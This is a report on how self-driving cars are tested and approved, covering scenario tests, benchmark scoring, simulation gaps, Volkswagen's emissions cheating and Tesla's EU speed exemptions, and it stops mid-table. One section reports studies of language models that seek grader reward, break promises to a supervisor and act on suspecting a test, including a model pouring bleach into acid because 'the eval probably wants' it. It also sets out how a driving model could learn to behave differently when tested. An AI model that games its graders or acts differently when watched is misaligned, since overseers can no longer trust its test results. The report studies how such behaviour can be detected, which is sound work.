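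A self-driving car that puts efficiency before safety can pass a test because the test only checks whether it avoids a collision. If testers instead recorded the gap it leaves to other road users, they would see on the first run that the gap is too small. UN Regulation 157 sets minimum gaps for motorways, but few rules set them for passing a cyclist or pulling out at a junction.

A car can also pass by luck. Li and colleagues describe a car joining a main road while another car approaches along it at the same speed. If the two can touch only within 5 metres of the merge point, they collide only when their distances from that point differ by 10 metres or less. A merging car that ignores other traffic and starts 100 metres from the merge point would pass 90% of its runs if the tester placed the other car at random within 200 metres of that point. Li and colleagues therefore want only test cases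 that the car would fail if it simply kept its speed.

### The University of Michigan's two tests

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) combine a list of scenarios with long drives in simulated traffic. They tried both on Autoware.Universe, an open-source automated driving system widely used in research, in a simulated copy of a university test track.

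The first part, the Driver Licensing Test, has 14 scenarios covering 71.5% of the crash types recorded in similar city driving. Each scenario contains dozens of cases. For cut-ins, the researchers took 11,701 real examples from a driving dataset and calculated how hard the automated car would have to brake in each possible case. They dropped the trivial and impossible cases and graded the rest as low, medium or high risk by comparing the braking required with how hard people brake. The car runs each case three times and fails the whole test if it collides in any run.

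| Scenario | Cases | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 46 | 32 |
| Following another car | 40 | 40 |
| A car in the next lane drifts over | 46 | 39 |
| An oncoming car drifts over | 51 | 0 |
| An oncoming car turns left across Autoware's path | 57 | 36 |
| Autoware turns left | 53 | 53 |
| Another car turns right into Autoware's path | 72 | 33 |
| Autoware turns right | 37 | 26 |
| A pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 33 | 7 |
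| A pedestrian crosses at a crosswalk | 50 | 50 |
| Autoware joins a roundabout | 40 | 40 |
| Another car joins the roundabout | 74 | 19 |
| A stopped vehicle blocks part of the road | 84 | 84 |
| Traffic light | 40 | 40 |

Autoware passed 6 of the 14 scenarios, according to the paper's abstract and results (its introduction gives eight). It did well at crosswalks and red lights, but mostly badly when another road user intruded on its path. In one low-risk case, a pedestrian stepped out 14.7 metres ahead, and the car braked late and gently and hit them.

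A car passes as long as it doesn't touch another car, so one that came within half a metre would still pass. Liu and colleagues also report the margins, such as an average closest distance of 5.5 metres when following another car.

The grading also gives faster cars an easier set of cases than they should face. The testers can't control the car's speed, so they measure it and build the cases around it. A child who appears 8 metres ahead of a car at 20 mph (32 km/h) is a hard case, because the car has to brake at 5 metres per second squared. At 30 mph (48 km/h) it would have to brake at about 11, which is more than ordinary tyres can manage, so the testers would class the case as impossible and leave it out.

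The second part, the Driving Intelligence Test, corrects for this because it counts every crash over whole trips, including those the car itself causes. Autoware drove about 3,500 laps among simulated vehicles. The simulated drivers sometimes failed to notice a car or a red light, and the researchers had adjusted how often they did so until the simulated traffic crashed about as often as real traffic in Michigan (2.93 crashes per million miles in the simulation and 3.00 in Michigan).

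At that rate the laps would have produced almost no crashes, so the researchers made dangerous moves by other drivers more common and then corrected for it. If a simulated driver would normally pull out dangerously once in 100,000 encounters, the simulator can make this happen 3,000 times as often, in 3% of encounters, and count each resulting crash as 1/3,000 of a crash. The estimated crash rate stays the same on average but takes far fewer laps to reach.

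Autoware crashed 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The laps also exposed faults that the list of scenarios had missed. When another car edged into a small roundabout at a particular angle, Autoware planned a new path and then froze. It also stopped at a green light for a car on the side road because its prediction software didn't account for that car's red light. It crashed several times in roundabouts because it kept going when it had right of way, even though other drivers clearly weren't going to stop.

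Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the exact position of every object instead of having it use its cameras, so the crashes came from its driving decisions and not from errors in perception. The study is therefore a better test of how much risk the software takes than of the whole car. But it did not cover traffic flow or delay, and a crash rate can't show whether a car crashed because its software put saving time ahead of safety unless the time saved is measured too.

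On the real track, the researchers tried two of the scenarios on a Tesla running version 12.5.5 of FSD, a driver-assistance system. The car, which had settled at 20 mph, stopped for a dummy car turning across its path and for a child dummy crossing the road in all ten cases. These results are a good sign for its braking at that speed, but they are little evidence of the speed it would choose on a street in Brussels.

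### Waymo tries the standard track tests

*Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems* (Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) describes Waymo's tests of its own automated driving system on some of the hardest published track tests for driver assistance and emergency braking. Most of these came from Euro NCAP, the European consumer programme that gives cars star ratings for safety, and the rest from an NHTSA draft. The Waymo car had no collisions in any run, but the tests rarely worked as their designers had intended.

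One Euro NCAP test sends a child dummy out from behind two parked cars. The Waymo car detected the dummy before it went out of sight, kept track of it and slowed down early, so the emergency never happened. In a test with a cyclist dummy, the car's sensors could see over and under the parked cars. The car also slowed down just because cars were parked there or because its map showed a junction ahead.

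To create an emergency for the Waymo car, the testers added more and taller vehicles and blocked the gaps underneath them. They also deleted a side road and a stop sign from the car's map and covered the signs on the track. In another test, they had another car cut in 3 metres ahead of it instead of 7.5. The Waymo car still avoided every collision.

Schnelle and colleagues conclude that these protocols are unsuitable for an ADS. The protocols prescribe a path and a speed, while an ADS chooses its own. They also don't specify the map, although errors in it could make the test unfair, and someone could falsify it to rig the result. Track equipment can't safely reproduce the most violent crashes between cars, and a tester can't try every combination of relevant details, from lane markings to the height of a parked van. Schnelle and colleagues would rely instead on simulation and on-road testing,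 including Waymo's own library of thousands of scenario variations.

All five authors worked at Waymo, and the company has an obvious interest in the answer. A standard test run by outsiders would let the public compare it with its rivals, whereas Waymo controls its own library. The technical complaint is still a good one, and anybody can see the problem with a hidden-child test in which the child isn't hidden. It is less clear that the remedy is to give up on such tests, since an independent laboratory could also park a taller van. (A company with robotaxis already in service can point to its crash record as well, which a newcomer can't.)

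In the original tests, the Waymo slowed down beside parked cars before any child appeared, which the testers had not intended. They changed the map and signs to suppress this behaviour so that the car would arrive at the required speed. This matters to anyone worried about efficiency, because slowing down early takes time but makes driving safer. After the changes, a car that never slows for parked cars could do just as well as the Waymo, provided that its emergency braking was as good.

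### The point where caution turns into progress

A test can directly target the decision between waiting and going. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) do this in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* by calculating the hardest situation a car could still handle safely, which they call a critical test case.

Take a car that must give way at a junction. It is 20 metres from the crossing point and travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). If it can brake at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 10 metres to stop, so waiting is safe. If it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared instead, it reaches the crossing point after 1.7 seconds at 13.4 metres per second. Going is then safe on two conditions (leaving out the length of the cars):

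- a car approaching on the main road at 20 metres per second is at least 34 metres away, so that it arrives later;
- any stationary car beyond the junction is at least 18 metres past the crossing point, so that there is room to stop.

In the critical case, the approaching car is 34 metres away and the stationary one is 18 metres away. If either is closer, the only safe choice is to wait. The tester then moves the two cars nearer and farther in small steps and records when the automated car goes.

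Li and colleagues tested four open-source systems this way: Apollo, Autoware and the autopilots supplied with the Carla and LGSVL simulators. All four had serious defects, and most of the accidents happened when the car switched from caution to progress, mainly because the software overestimated what the car could do. Starting from rest at a traffic light, Apollo set off even when it couldn't clear the junction before the side road's light turned green. It also entered on red when it approached at 72 km/h with a stationary car not far beyond the junction. The researchers attributed these violations to software that didn't account for how long the lights take to change.

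Autoware was both too cautious and unsafe when joining a main road from a standstill. It could have merged safely when the approaching car started 60 metres away, but it still waited when that car started 200 metres away. With a starting distance of 205 metres, Autoware pulled out just as the other car reached the merge point and drove into its side. At 210 metres, with the same space ahead, it merged without trouble.

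As far as anyone can tell, these were mistakes of judgement rather than a preference for speed, but a preference for speed would show up in the same place. A car that regularly goes with a calculated margin of a tenth of a second takes a greater risk than one that waits for a margin of two seconds, and a tester can see the difference in the results without seeing the planner's weights.

In their 2025 paper, Li and colleagues added four end-to-end systems and found a worse problem. Five of the eight driving systems sometimes handled a tight gap but failed with a wider one. This contradicts engineers' usual assumption that a system that passes a hard test will pass an easier one of the same kind. All four end-to-end systems failed this way, in 1.7% to 7.3% of cases in the scenarios where it occurred. The fifth was Apollo, which did so in 3.9% of lane-change cases.

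Small changes that should have been irrelevant also affected the results. One end-to-end system, LMDrive, merged ahead of a car 35 metres away, but waited when the researchers added a second car behind the first. The Carla autopilot crossed a junction safely from one starting point, but when the researchers restarted it from a position and speed it had reached during that run, it accelerated less and crashed. Earlier work by the same group had shown that rotating the whole scene on the map could turn a pass into a failure.

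If so, a pass is evidence about the exact situation tested but not much evidence about similar ones. The researchers conclude that strong safety guarantees are impossible unless developers design systems to be consistent in this sense, and they doubt that anyone knows how to do that for an end-to-end system. All eight systems were open-source research software. Commercial ones may well be more consistent, but a regulator would have to check.

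### Tuning a car to a known test

Autoware's merge also shows how easily a maker could tune a car to a published test. A test that placed the approaching car only at 200 and 210 metres would record two passes and miss the crash at 205. An engineer who knows the test distances can adjust the software until the car passes at those distances, without making it any safer at others. This can happen without any intent to cheat, since engineers routinely fix whatever fails, and without the car detecting that it is being tested, which is a separate problem.

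The usual defence against gaming a test is to vary it. Liu and colleagues randomised the starting positions and behaviour of the other vehicles on every lap, partly for this reason. A regulator could publish the range of speeds and distances but keep the exact values secret. This protects against cars tuned to specific test values, but not against a pass mark that is too easy. If the test counts only collisions, a maker can still tune the car to miss everything by a few centimetres and arrive sooner.

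### What a near miss costs on a benchmark

Researchers compare driving models on shared benchmarks, and the scoring affects what they build. NAVSIM, on which Ye and colleagues saw progress rise and safety fall, is among the most widely used. Its standard score, which Dauner and colleagues introduced in 2024, covers a plan for the next four seconds:

score = no at-fault collision × staying on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) ÷ 12

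Each term runs from 0 to 1, and researchers usually multiply the result by 100. Progress is relative to how far a rule-based reference planner got in the same scene, so a plan loses no points for waiting when the reference planner also had to wait. Time to collision scores 0 if the car comes within about a second of hitting something on its current course, and 1 otherwise.

Here are five invented plans for a car that comes up behind a cyclist, in a scene where the reference planner found room to pass:

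| Plan | Progress | Time to collision | Comfort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and wait | 0 | 1 | 1 | 58 |
| Slow down, then pass | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 83 |
| Pass at full speed, just outside the time limit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Pass at full speed, inside the time limit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 58 |
| Hit the cyclist | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A plan earns no extra points for leaving more margin than the limit requires, so the third plan beats the second by 17 points although it leaves the cyclist less room to wobble. A near miss at full speed scores the same as stopping safely. The time limit also does little to protect someone beside the car, because a car that passes them with 20 cm to spare isn't on course to hit anything.

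A collision reduces a scene's score to zero, but gains in other scenes can make up for it. A model that always chose the third plan over the second would score higher on average as long as it hit the cyclist less than one time in six. For a model that averages 90, one extra point of progress adds 0.42 points to the overall score, enough to offset a collision in about one scene in 216. Each scene lasts four seconds, so that is a collision every 14 minutes, far more often than any passenger would accept. NAVSIM favours difficult scenes, so this isn't a crash rate for ordinary driving.

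The second version of NAVSIM adds terms for red lights, driving direction and lane keeping, but still gives progress and time to collision equal weight. No regulator uses either version to approve cars.

### Simulated traffic

NAVSIM replays recorded traffic, so the other vehicles do what they did on the day, whatever the automated car does. If the automated car slows down more than the original driver did, the replayed car behind may run into it. Benchmarks deal with this by counting only collisions that are the automated car's fault, but they still can't record the trouble it causes for others. If the automated car forces its way into a gap, no other vehicle brakes, swerves or hits a third car as a result. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that a fixed recording can't show how the car's actions change what it sees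 next.

Simulated drivers can instead be made to react, but they may react too well. Liu and colleagues note that the standard formulas for following another car and changing lanes describe traffic that never crashes, so the team had to add inattention. Suppose an automated car pulls in 10 metres ahead of somebody driving 5 metres per second faster. A simulated driver who responds at once needs to brake at only 1.25 metres per second squared, which passengers would barely notice. A person who takes a second and a half to respond has 2.5 metres left and must brake at 5 metres per second squared, and someone who glances at a phone for two seconds hits the car.

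In a simulator full of perfect drivers, pushing in appears safe because the other drivers always avoid a collision. A model trained there can learn that other people always give way, and a test in the same simulator won't reveal the mistake. This is probably the most worrying gap in simulator testing for a car that puts efficiency first, because the better the simulated drivers are at avoiding collisions, the less visible the risk the car creates.

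Developers can also make simulated drivers hostile to find failures faster, but a long list of the resulting crashes can be as misleading as a clean record, because it can make the car look less safe than it is. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 192 accidents generated by one such tool, in which other vehicles were to blame for 151. Another tool produced 52 accidents, which were 4 distinct ones repeated with irrelevant changes.

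### How well simulation predicts the road

Even if its traffic is perfectly realistic, a simulator still has to imitate the car and its sensors. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) measured what this imitation misses, using a small model car on indoor tracks and a simulated copy of both. It tested two driving systems, a modular one with a depth sensor and an end-to-end one with a camera.

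| System and track | Failures in reality | Failures in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Separate parts, difficult track | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| End-to-end, difficult track | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The simulator passed a modular system that failed half its real runs, and it failed another system that drove well in reality. To find the cause of the first error, the researchers gave the modular system the exact positions of the obstacles. It then completed all eight runs both in reality and in simulation, so the real failures had come from perception rather than planning or steering.

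The simulated car also handled differently from the real one, such as by making left turns about 45% tighter, but the researchers found that perception errors mattered more. The best substitute for a real test was mixed reality, in which the real car drove the real track while a computer inserted virtual obstacles into its sensor data. It produced the same number of failures as the real test in all three rows of the table. These are tiny samples from a toy-sized car, so the exact rates mean little for a car on a motorway, but they show that a simulator can give a clear result that is wrong.

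Testing with perfect information makes a planner that leaves small gaps look safer than it is. If the simulator tells the car exactly where a cyclist is, the car can pass with 30 cm to spare and never crash. On the road, the same car would hit the cyclist if it judged them to be 40 cm farther away than they were. A car that leaves 1.5 metres would avoid a crash despite the same error, but the two cars look equally safe in simulation.

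Comparisons using full-size cars are harder to find. *DriveE2E*, a 2025 benchmark that rebuilds real junctions in the CARLA simulator, has no controlled road results to compare with its simulated ones. Its developers say this is because they can't repeat the same traffic at a real junction, staging it would endanger other people, and moving a research model into a real car takes a lot of engineering.

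*Sim2Val* (2025) found more encouraging results when it compared real drives with simulated versions of the same scenes, 138 at junctions and 75 on bends. The simulated and real figures had correlations above 0.9 for the closest distance to another vehicle at junctions and for how far the car strayed from the middle of the lane on bends. Adding 781 simulated junction scenes cut the statistical variance of the estimated average closest distance by 83%, about as much as collecting nearly six times as many real drives would. A simulator could add half a metre to every distance and still have a correlation of 0.9, but a tester who has some real drives to compare can correct for that.

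There is little evidence on whether simulated and real tests produce the same verdict, as opposed to similar distances or images. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies that try to measure or narrow the gap between simulation and reality. Only 34 report a safety outcome such as collisions, and 8 report how often the car passed or a human had to take over. Many more compare how well the car recognises objects, although a more realistic image may make no difference to how the car drives. The researchers want testers to run the same cases in simulation and in reality and publish how often the verdicts differ, with a separate count of cars that pass in the simulator but fail outside it.

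Until someone does this for a car on sale, passing a simulated test is weak evidence about how often that car will crash. The *Sim2Val* results suggest that simulation is already better at showing how close a car gets to other vehicles.

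## Systems that behave differently when tested

People who rely on simulator or track tests expect the car to drive the same way on the road. A car that recognizes tests drives differently once they are over, whether engineers programmed the difference or a model learned it. Volkswagen's engineers programmed a difference of this kind, but it affected how the engines ran rather than how the cars drove.

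### Volkswagen's diesel engines

In the United States, Volkswagen and its brands Audi and Porsche sold about 590,000 diesel cars (model years 2009 to 2016) with software that detected emissions tests. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the emissions controls fully on only during a test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which harm health.

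Researchers at West Virginia University, not the EPA, discovered this by measuring emissions on the road, as Krisher and Daly (2015) reported for the Associated Press. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how the researchers put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on five Californian routes, including motorways, city streets and hills. One car exceeded the NOx limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by 5 to 20. The third met the limit everywhere except in the hills.

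Both high-emitting cars easily passed the test in the laboratory of California's air regulator. The worse one emitted 0.022 grams of NOx per kilometre there, about half the limit, and roughly 30 to 70 times that on the road. Neither car had shown a fault code. The laboratory test included a cold start, when engines usually emit more NOx, while the road tests began with warm engines. Emissions should therefore, if anything, have been lower on the road.

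A gap like this shows that something is wrong but not what it is. Thompson and colleagues warned against generalising from three cars. In September 2015, 16 months after their report, the EPA formally accused Volkswagen of using the software. In 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion in civil settlements.

### Emissions tests move onto the road

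In Europe, diesel cars that met the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre averaged 700 to 800 on the road, according to the European Commission's *Clean Mobility*. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, cites a European Parliament investigation that blamed weak test procedures and enforcement. An engine tuned to a gentle, fixed laboratory cycle can produce a gap that large even if its software doesn't detect the test.

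The European Commission had been working on a road test for emissions since 2007. Since September 2017, new models have had to pass one, with portable measuring equipment on the car, as well as an improved laboratory test. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016) phased in the road limit for NOx. At first a car could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, or 168 milligrams per kilometre, and later only the laboratory limit plus an allowance for measurement error. The Joint Research Centre reports that cars approved under the road test emit substantially less NOx than earlier ones.

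American regulators made their tests less predictable. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA (2015) told manufacturers that it might test any car under any conditions reasonably expected in normal use, to look for software of this kind.

### What a driving model would have to learn

A driving model could learn to drive differently when tested only if it could tell test situations from ordinary driving and its training favoured that difference in behaviour.

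A self-driving car can probably tell an approval test from ordinary driving easily. Learned models pick up whatever patterns help them score well, including irrelevant ones. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a pneumonia-diagnosis system that learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. An empty proving ground with a dummy pedestrian surely differs more from a city street than one hospital's X-rays do from another's.

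Whether training favours cars that behave differently when tested depends on how developers score the driving. Suppose a car passes a cyclist in 1,000 training scenes, 100 on a test track and 900 on ordinary streets. Passing too close saves time and earns 1 point. The developers deduct 50 points for this, but only on the track, where they have equipment to measure the gap.

| What the model does | Total score |
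|---|---|
| Always leaves a wide gap | 0 |
| Always passes close | −4,000 |
| Leaves a wide gap on the track and passes close on streets | 900 |

Training would favour the third model, which leaves a wide gap only where someone measures it. If the developers deducted 50 points everywhere, a model would score best by always leaving a wide gap, and it would gain nothing by distinguishing the track from the street.

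Imitation learning could have the same result without any reward. If professional test drivers recorded the track scenes and hurried commuters recorded the street scenes, a model that copied both accurately would drive carefully on the track and hurry on the street.

Cars are unlikely to learn this behaviour from official approval tests, which normally come after training and involve few runs. They are more likely to learn it from a company's own tests, which engineers use repeatedly to decide what to fix and which version to keep. If the company's tests resemble the official ones, a car may respond to both in the same way. This explanation is plausible but remains hypothetical.

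There appears to be no published case of an automated driving system or a driver assistance system that learned to recognise a regulator's tests. This is only mildly reassuring, because Volkswagen's software was on American roads for years before anyone exposed it, even though any laboratory with the right equipment could measure the emissions it affected.

### What language models have learned about their graders

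Language models provide better evidence, though it is only an analogy for driving. Højmark and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and at OpenAI studied "reward-seeking", in which a model does what it believes will be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its output. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves just like a well-behaved one as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

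The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, made two copies of each, and trained the copies on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. None of the documents showed a model acting on these preferences, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

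Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, on a coding task that it could complete only by using the tool. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often the copies broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
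| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Late in training, the model's honesty depended heavily on whether it thought the grader rewarded honesty. There was a similar trend with trivial matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The model also sided increasingly with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership. When the documents set users against the leadership instead, the results changed comparatively little during training, so the model hadn't simply become more suggestible.

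Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on a model that Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained until it cheated on coding tests. It shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. This suggests the method measures something real. But the evidence of growth during training comes from one run and mostly short coding tasks, and training on invented documents may have changed the models in other ways. The experiment also didn't measure whether a model can tell a test from real use.

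Other researchers have studied that question, with mixed results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises findings that models can often tell when they are being tested, and that larger models are better at it. It also cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), one group changed models' safety-related behaviour by manipulating their awareness of being tested, while another found at most small effects when it added or removed remarks about a test in the models' reasoning.

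The experiment closest to driving used a simulated robot arm. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave six models household and laboratory tasks with a hidden hazard. Where the models' reasoning was visible, they suspected a test in 19% of episodes that called for a single answer or plan, but in only 6% of those that required controlling a robot step by step. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Some of that difference may come from the setting, because models were both more suspicious and safer when they only had to give an answer. Alt found that suspecting a test had no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, DeepSeek noted that it was probably in a test and that the right answer might be to refuse, but it poured bleach into hydrochloric acid anyway, reasoning that "the eval probably wants the pour done."

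Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, in cars as in chatbots, and good behaviour in a test may depend on conditions that don't hold elsewhere. But language models are trained on text about graders, AI companies and safety tests, and can apply that information in new situations. If a driving model is trained only on camera images and vehicle movements, its training data contains nothing about regulators. It could respond only to features of a test that its training had linked to a different way of driving. This difference may not last, because some research systems, such as LMDrive, already use a language model to drive.

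### A tuned car and a car that recognises tests

A car that does better in tests than on the road may simply have had more practice at the test manoeuvres. To separate this from test recognition, an inspector can vary the manoeuvre and the surroundings independently. Here are invented gaps that two cars might leave when passing a cyclist:

| Situation | Car tuned to known manoeuvres | Car that recognises tests |
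|---|---|---|
| Known manoeuvre, test track | 1.5 m | 1.5 m |
| Known manoeuvre, ordinary street | 1.5 m | 1.0 m |
| New manoeuvre, test track | 1.0 m | 1.5 m |
| New manoeuvre, ordinary street | 1.0 m | 1.0 m |

An inspector who compares only the first and last rows can't tell the two cars apart. The middle rows show whether the better driving depends on the manoeuvre, which indicates tuning, or on surroundings that look like a test, which indicates test recognition.

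Real results would be harder to interpret, because a dry, well-marked track makes a cyclist easier to detect, so a car with poor perception may also do better there. Some differences are desirable too, since a car should leave more room on a street with potholes. The inspector therefore has to keep the road width, light, speeds and visibility as similar as possible before attributing a difference in behavior to the surroundings.

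### How regulators can look for it

The simplest check is to test cars without telling the maker. An inspector can borrow a customer's car to test its driver assistance on ordinary roads, much as johanna.be did in Brussels, or book a ride in a robotaxi.

The European Commission already has some of the powers it would need. The EU's framework regulation for type approval (European Union, 2024) requires the Commission to run its own laboratory and road tests on statistically relevant samples of vehicles and their systems. The samples can include customers' cars if the owners agree. The Commission may hire a testing body, but not the one that did the original approval test. Manufacturers must also give qualified outside testers the settings needed to repeat the approval tests, subject to commercial secrecy. According to JTTRI, a Japanese transport research institute, these rules have applied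 since September 2020 and aim to prevent another emissions scandal.

Regulators can also vary the official tests by changing the speeds and layouts and by staging the same manoeuvre on a track and on a closed public street. Changing only the speeds would expose a car tuned to particular speeds but could miss one that recognises when it is being tested, because every run would still look like a test.

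Inspectors can also compare a car's behaviour in tests with data from the fleet. Suppose a car leaves cyclists an average of 1.5 metres in official tests and 1.2 metres in ordinary use, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres in both. About 17 passes of each kind would give an inspector an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A fleet could supply that many in minutes. A fair comparison is difficult because the tests and the fleet data must involve the same software version and similar streets, traffic and weather.

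Emissions law offers two precedents for checking cars after approval. The European Union extended its road tests to cars already in use, so that models must keep meeting the limits after they are approved. Its newest emissions standard, Euro 7, also covers on-board monitoring systems. Euro 7 has applied to newly approved models since 29 November 2026, according to The Portugal Brief's *From 29 November, Europe Starts Counting the Particles* (2026).

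Emissions rules also allow some differences in behaviour. An engine may switch to an "auxiliary emission strategy" under certain conditions, but the European Union requires the car to indicate when it does so, and documentation lets authorities check whether the strategy explains high readings. A carmaker could likewise log which speed profile its driving software was using. This would help with differences that engineers had programmed, but a difference the software had learned may not correspond to any setting that could be logged.

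### Whether the law forbids it

In the EU, programming driving software to recognise approval tests can already be illegal. The framework regulation bans vehicles and systems "designed to incorporate" strategies that make them perform differently in tests and break the rules in normal use. The ban isn't limited to emissions, so it also covers automated driving systems (ADS) and driver assistance.

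It is less clear whether the ban covers a response that a model learned by itself, since nobody designed it. A maker that discovered the response and sold the car anyway would have a weaker defence, but the text doesn't settle the matter.

The American ban on defeat devices, reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller (2025), is part of emissions law. The EPA defines a defeat device as a device that bypasses or disables a required part of the emission control system, so software that only makes a car drive more carefully during tests isn't a defeat device. NHTSA could still treat such software as a safety defect if it created an unreasonable risk on the road.

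Even the European ban can still allow a car that puts efficiency first, because it applies only if the car breaks the rules in normal use. A maker would not break the ban if its robotaxi passed cyclists at a distance of 2 metres in approval tests and 1.5 metres afterwards, provided both distances met the requirements, even if the software had recognised every test.

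## Tesla's European approval and the right to exceed the speed limit

Tesla asked European regulators for permission to let its driver assistance exceed the speed limit. On its *Article 39* dashboard, Tesla lists the exemptions it requested for FSD (Supervised), including one that would let the car drive at a speed suited to the traffic around it, "even when this exceeds the detected speed limit." RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved the system on 10 April 2026, and EU countries may vote on 15 December on whether to allow it across the bloc.

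### Regulation 171 and the exemption for new technology

UN Regulation 171, from 2024, covers driver assistance systems such as FSD. Traficom (2026), Finland's transport authority, explains that similar systems already on sale require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, although authorities can approve hands-off driving on motorways. The regulation also limits which manoeuvres a car may start by itself and how hard it may corner.

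Tesla asked for five exemptions, so that FSD could:

- change lanes and make other manoeuvres on its own initiative on motorways, without asking the driver to hold the wheel, as long as the car can monitor the driver visually;
- do the same on all other roads;
- start such a manoeuvre even if it has just warned the driver to pay attention;
- corner harder than the regulation allows;
- raise its own maximum speed above the limit it has detected, to suit the traffic.

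Article 39 of EU Regulation 2018/858, the framework law for type approval, lets an authority approve new technology that conflicts with existing rules. According to *ADAS L2 developments*, a set of RDW slides dated 1 June (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026), the maker must explain why the technology is incompatible with the rules and describe its effects on safety and the environment. It must also present test results proving that the technology ensures at least as much safety as the requirements it would be exempt from. Ford used the same article to get hands-off motorway driving approved for its BlueCruise system, according to RDW.

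Such an approval is at first valid only in the country that grants it, though other member states may recognise it. Extending it to the whole EU requires a vote in the European Commission's Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles. At least 15 of the 27 countries, together having at least 65% of the EU's population, must agree. The Danish road authority told Reuters, whose report Claims Journal carried, that if the vote fails, the Dutch approval lapses after six months and the national approvals based on it also end.

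Gouweleeuw and Mostert give two reasons why an end-to-end system may not meet every requirement of Regulation 171. First, it is sometimes impractical to hold one large learned model to specific limits. If a lane change must begin within a set number of seconds after the indicator comes on, an engineer can write that limit into a conventional planner, but can only train a learned model towards it. Second, traditional tests depend on repeating a manoeuvre and getting the same result, which a learned model may not give. RDW's process therefore includes an audit of the whole organisation, a review of the maker's simulation tools, track tests and a "driving behaviour exam" on public roads.

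The argument about limits is reasonable for lane changes and cornering but weak for speed. Tesla's manual describes both of FSD's European speed functions as changes to a "max speed setting", and in the autumn Tesla cut one of them from 50% over the limit to 10%. If Tesla can hold an end-to-end model to 10% over the limit, it can presumably hold the model to the limit itself.

### Speed Offset and Contextual Max Speed

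The driver sets Speed Offset, which raises the car's maximum speed by a percentage above the limit the car has detected. With an offset of 10%, the maximum is 55 km/h where the car has detected a limit of 50. The car doesn't always drive at the maximum. Traficom explains that it keeps adapting to the situation, unlike ordinary cruise control, and that it can't exceed 120 km/h on Finnish motorways whatever the offset. Until November the driver could choose an offset of up to 50%. The highest offset is now 10%, and the setting returns to zero each time the car starts, according to Jakobi in *Tesla Assisted Driving*, a German news article of 2 December.

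Contextual Max Speed lets the car adjust its own maximum speed based on what its cameras see. Traficom describes it as a way for the car to follow the surrounding traffic when the speed limit it has detected is uncertain or wrong. Tesla states the same purpose on its dashboard. But Tesla's exemption request is broader, because it covers matching the surrounding traffic "in certain cases" without requiring that the detected limit be in doubt.

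Speed-limit warning systems, compulsory in new cars in the EU since 2024, misread up to one in four sign changes in tests by a British safety body, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*. A car that misreads the limit as 50 on a road where everyone else is driving at 70 is a nuisance and possibly a hazard.

Speed Offset is a poor remedy, though, because it also adds to the error when FSD displays too high a limit. In Brussels, johanna.be found FSD displaying a limit of 50 km/h in many 30 km/h zones. An offset of 50% would raise the maximum there to 75 km/h, two and a half times the real limit. An offset of 10% would raise it to 55 km/h, still far too fast for the street.

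The November cut also undermines the reason Traficom reports for having the offset. Drivers supposedly needed it so that the car wouldn't drive too slowly when it detected too low a limit. If the car reads 50 km/h on a road with a limit of 70, a 50% offset lets it reach 70, but a 10% offset leaves it 15 km/h too slow. At 10%, Speed Offset is mostly useful for driving slightly over a limit that the car has read correctly.

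### What the extra speed does in a crash

The energy a car carries into a crash rises with the square of its speed. Compared with a car travelling at a 50 km/h limit, a car at 75 km/h (50% over) has 1.5² = 2.25 times the energy, and a car at 55 km/h has 1.1² = 1.21 times. Braking distance rises by the same factors. The figures in the table are for a driver (or a car) that takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road.

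| Speed | Energy, relative to 50 km/h | Braking distance | Total stopping distance | Speed at the point where the 50 km/h car stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
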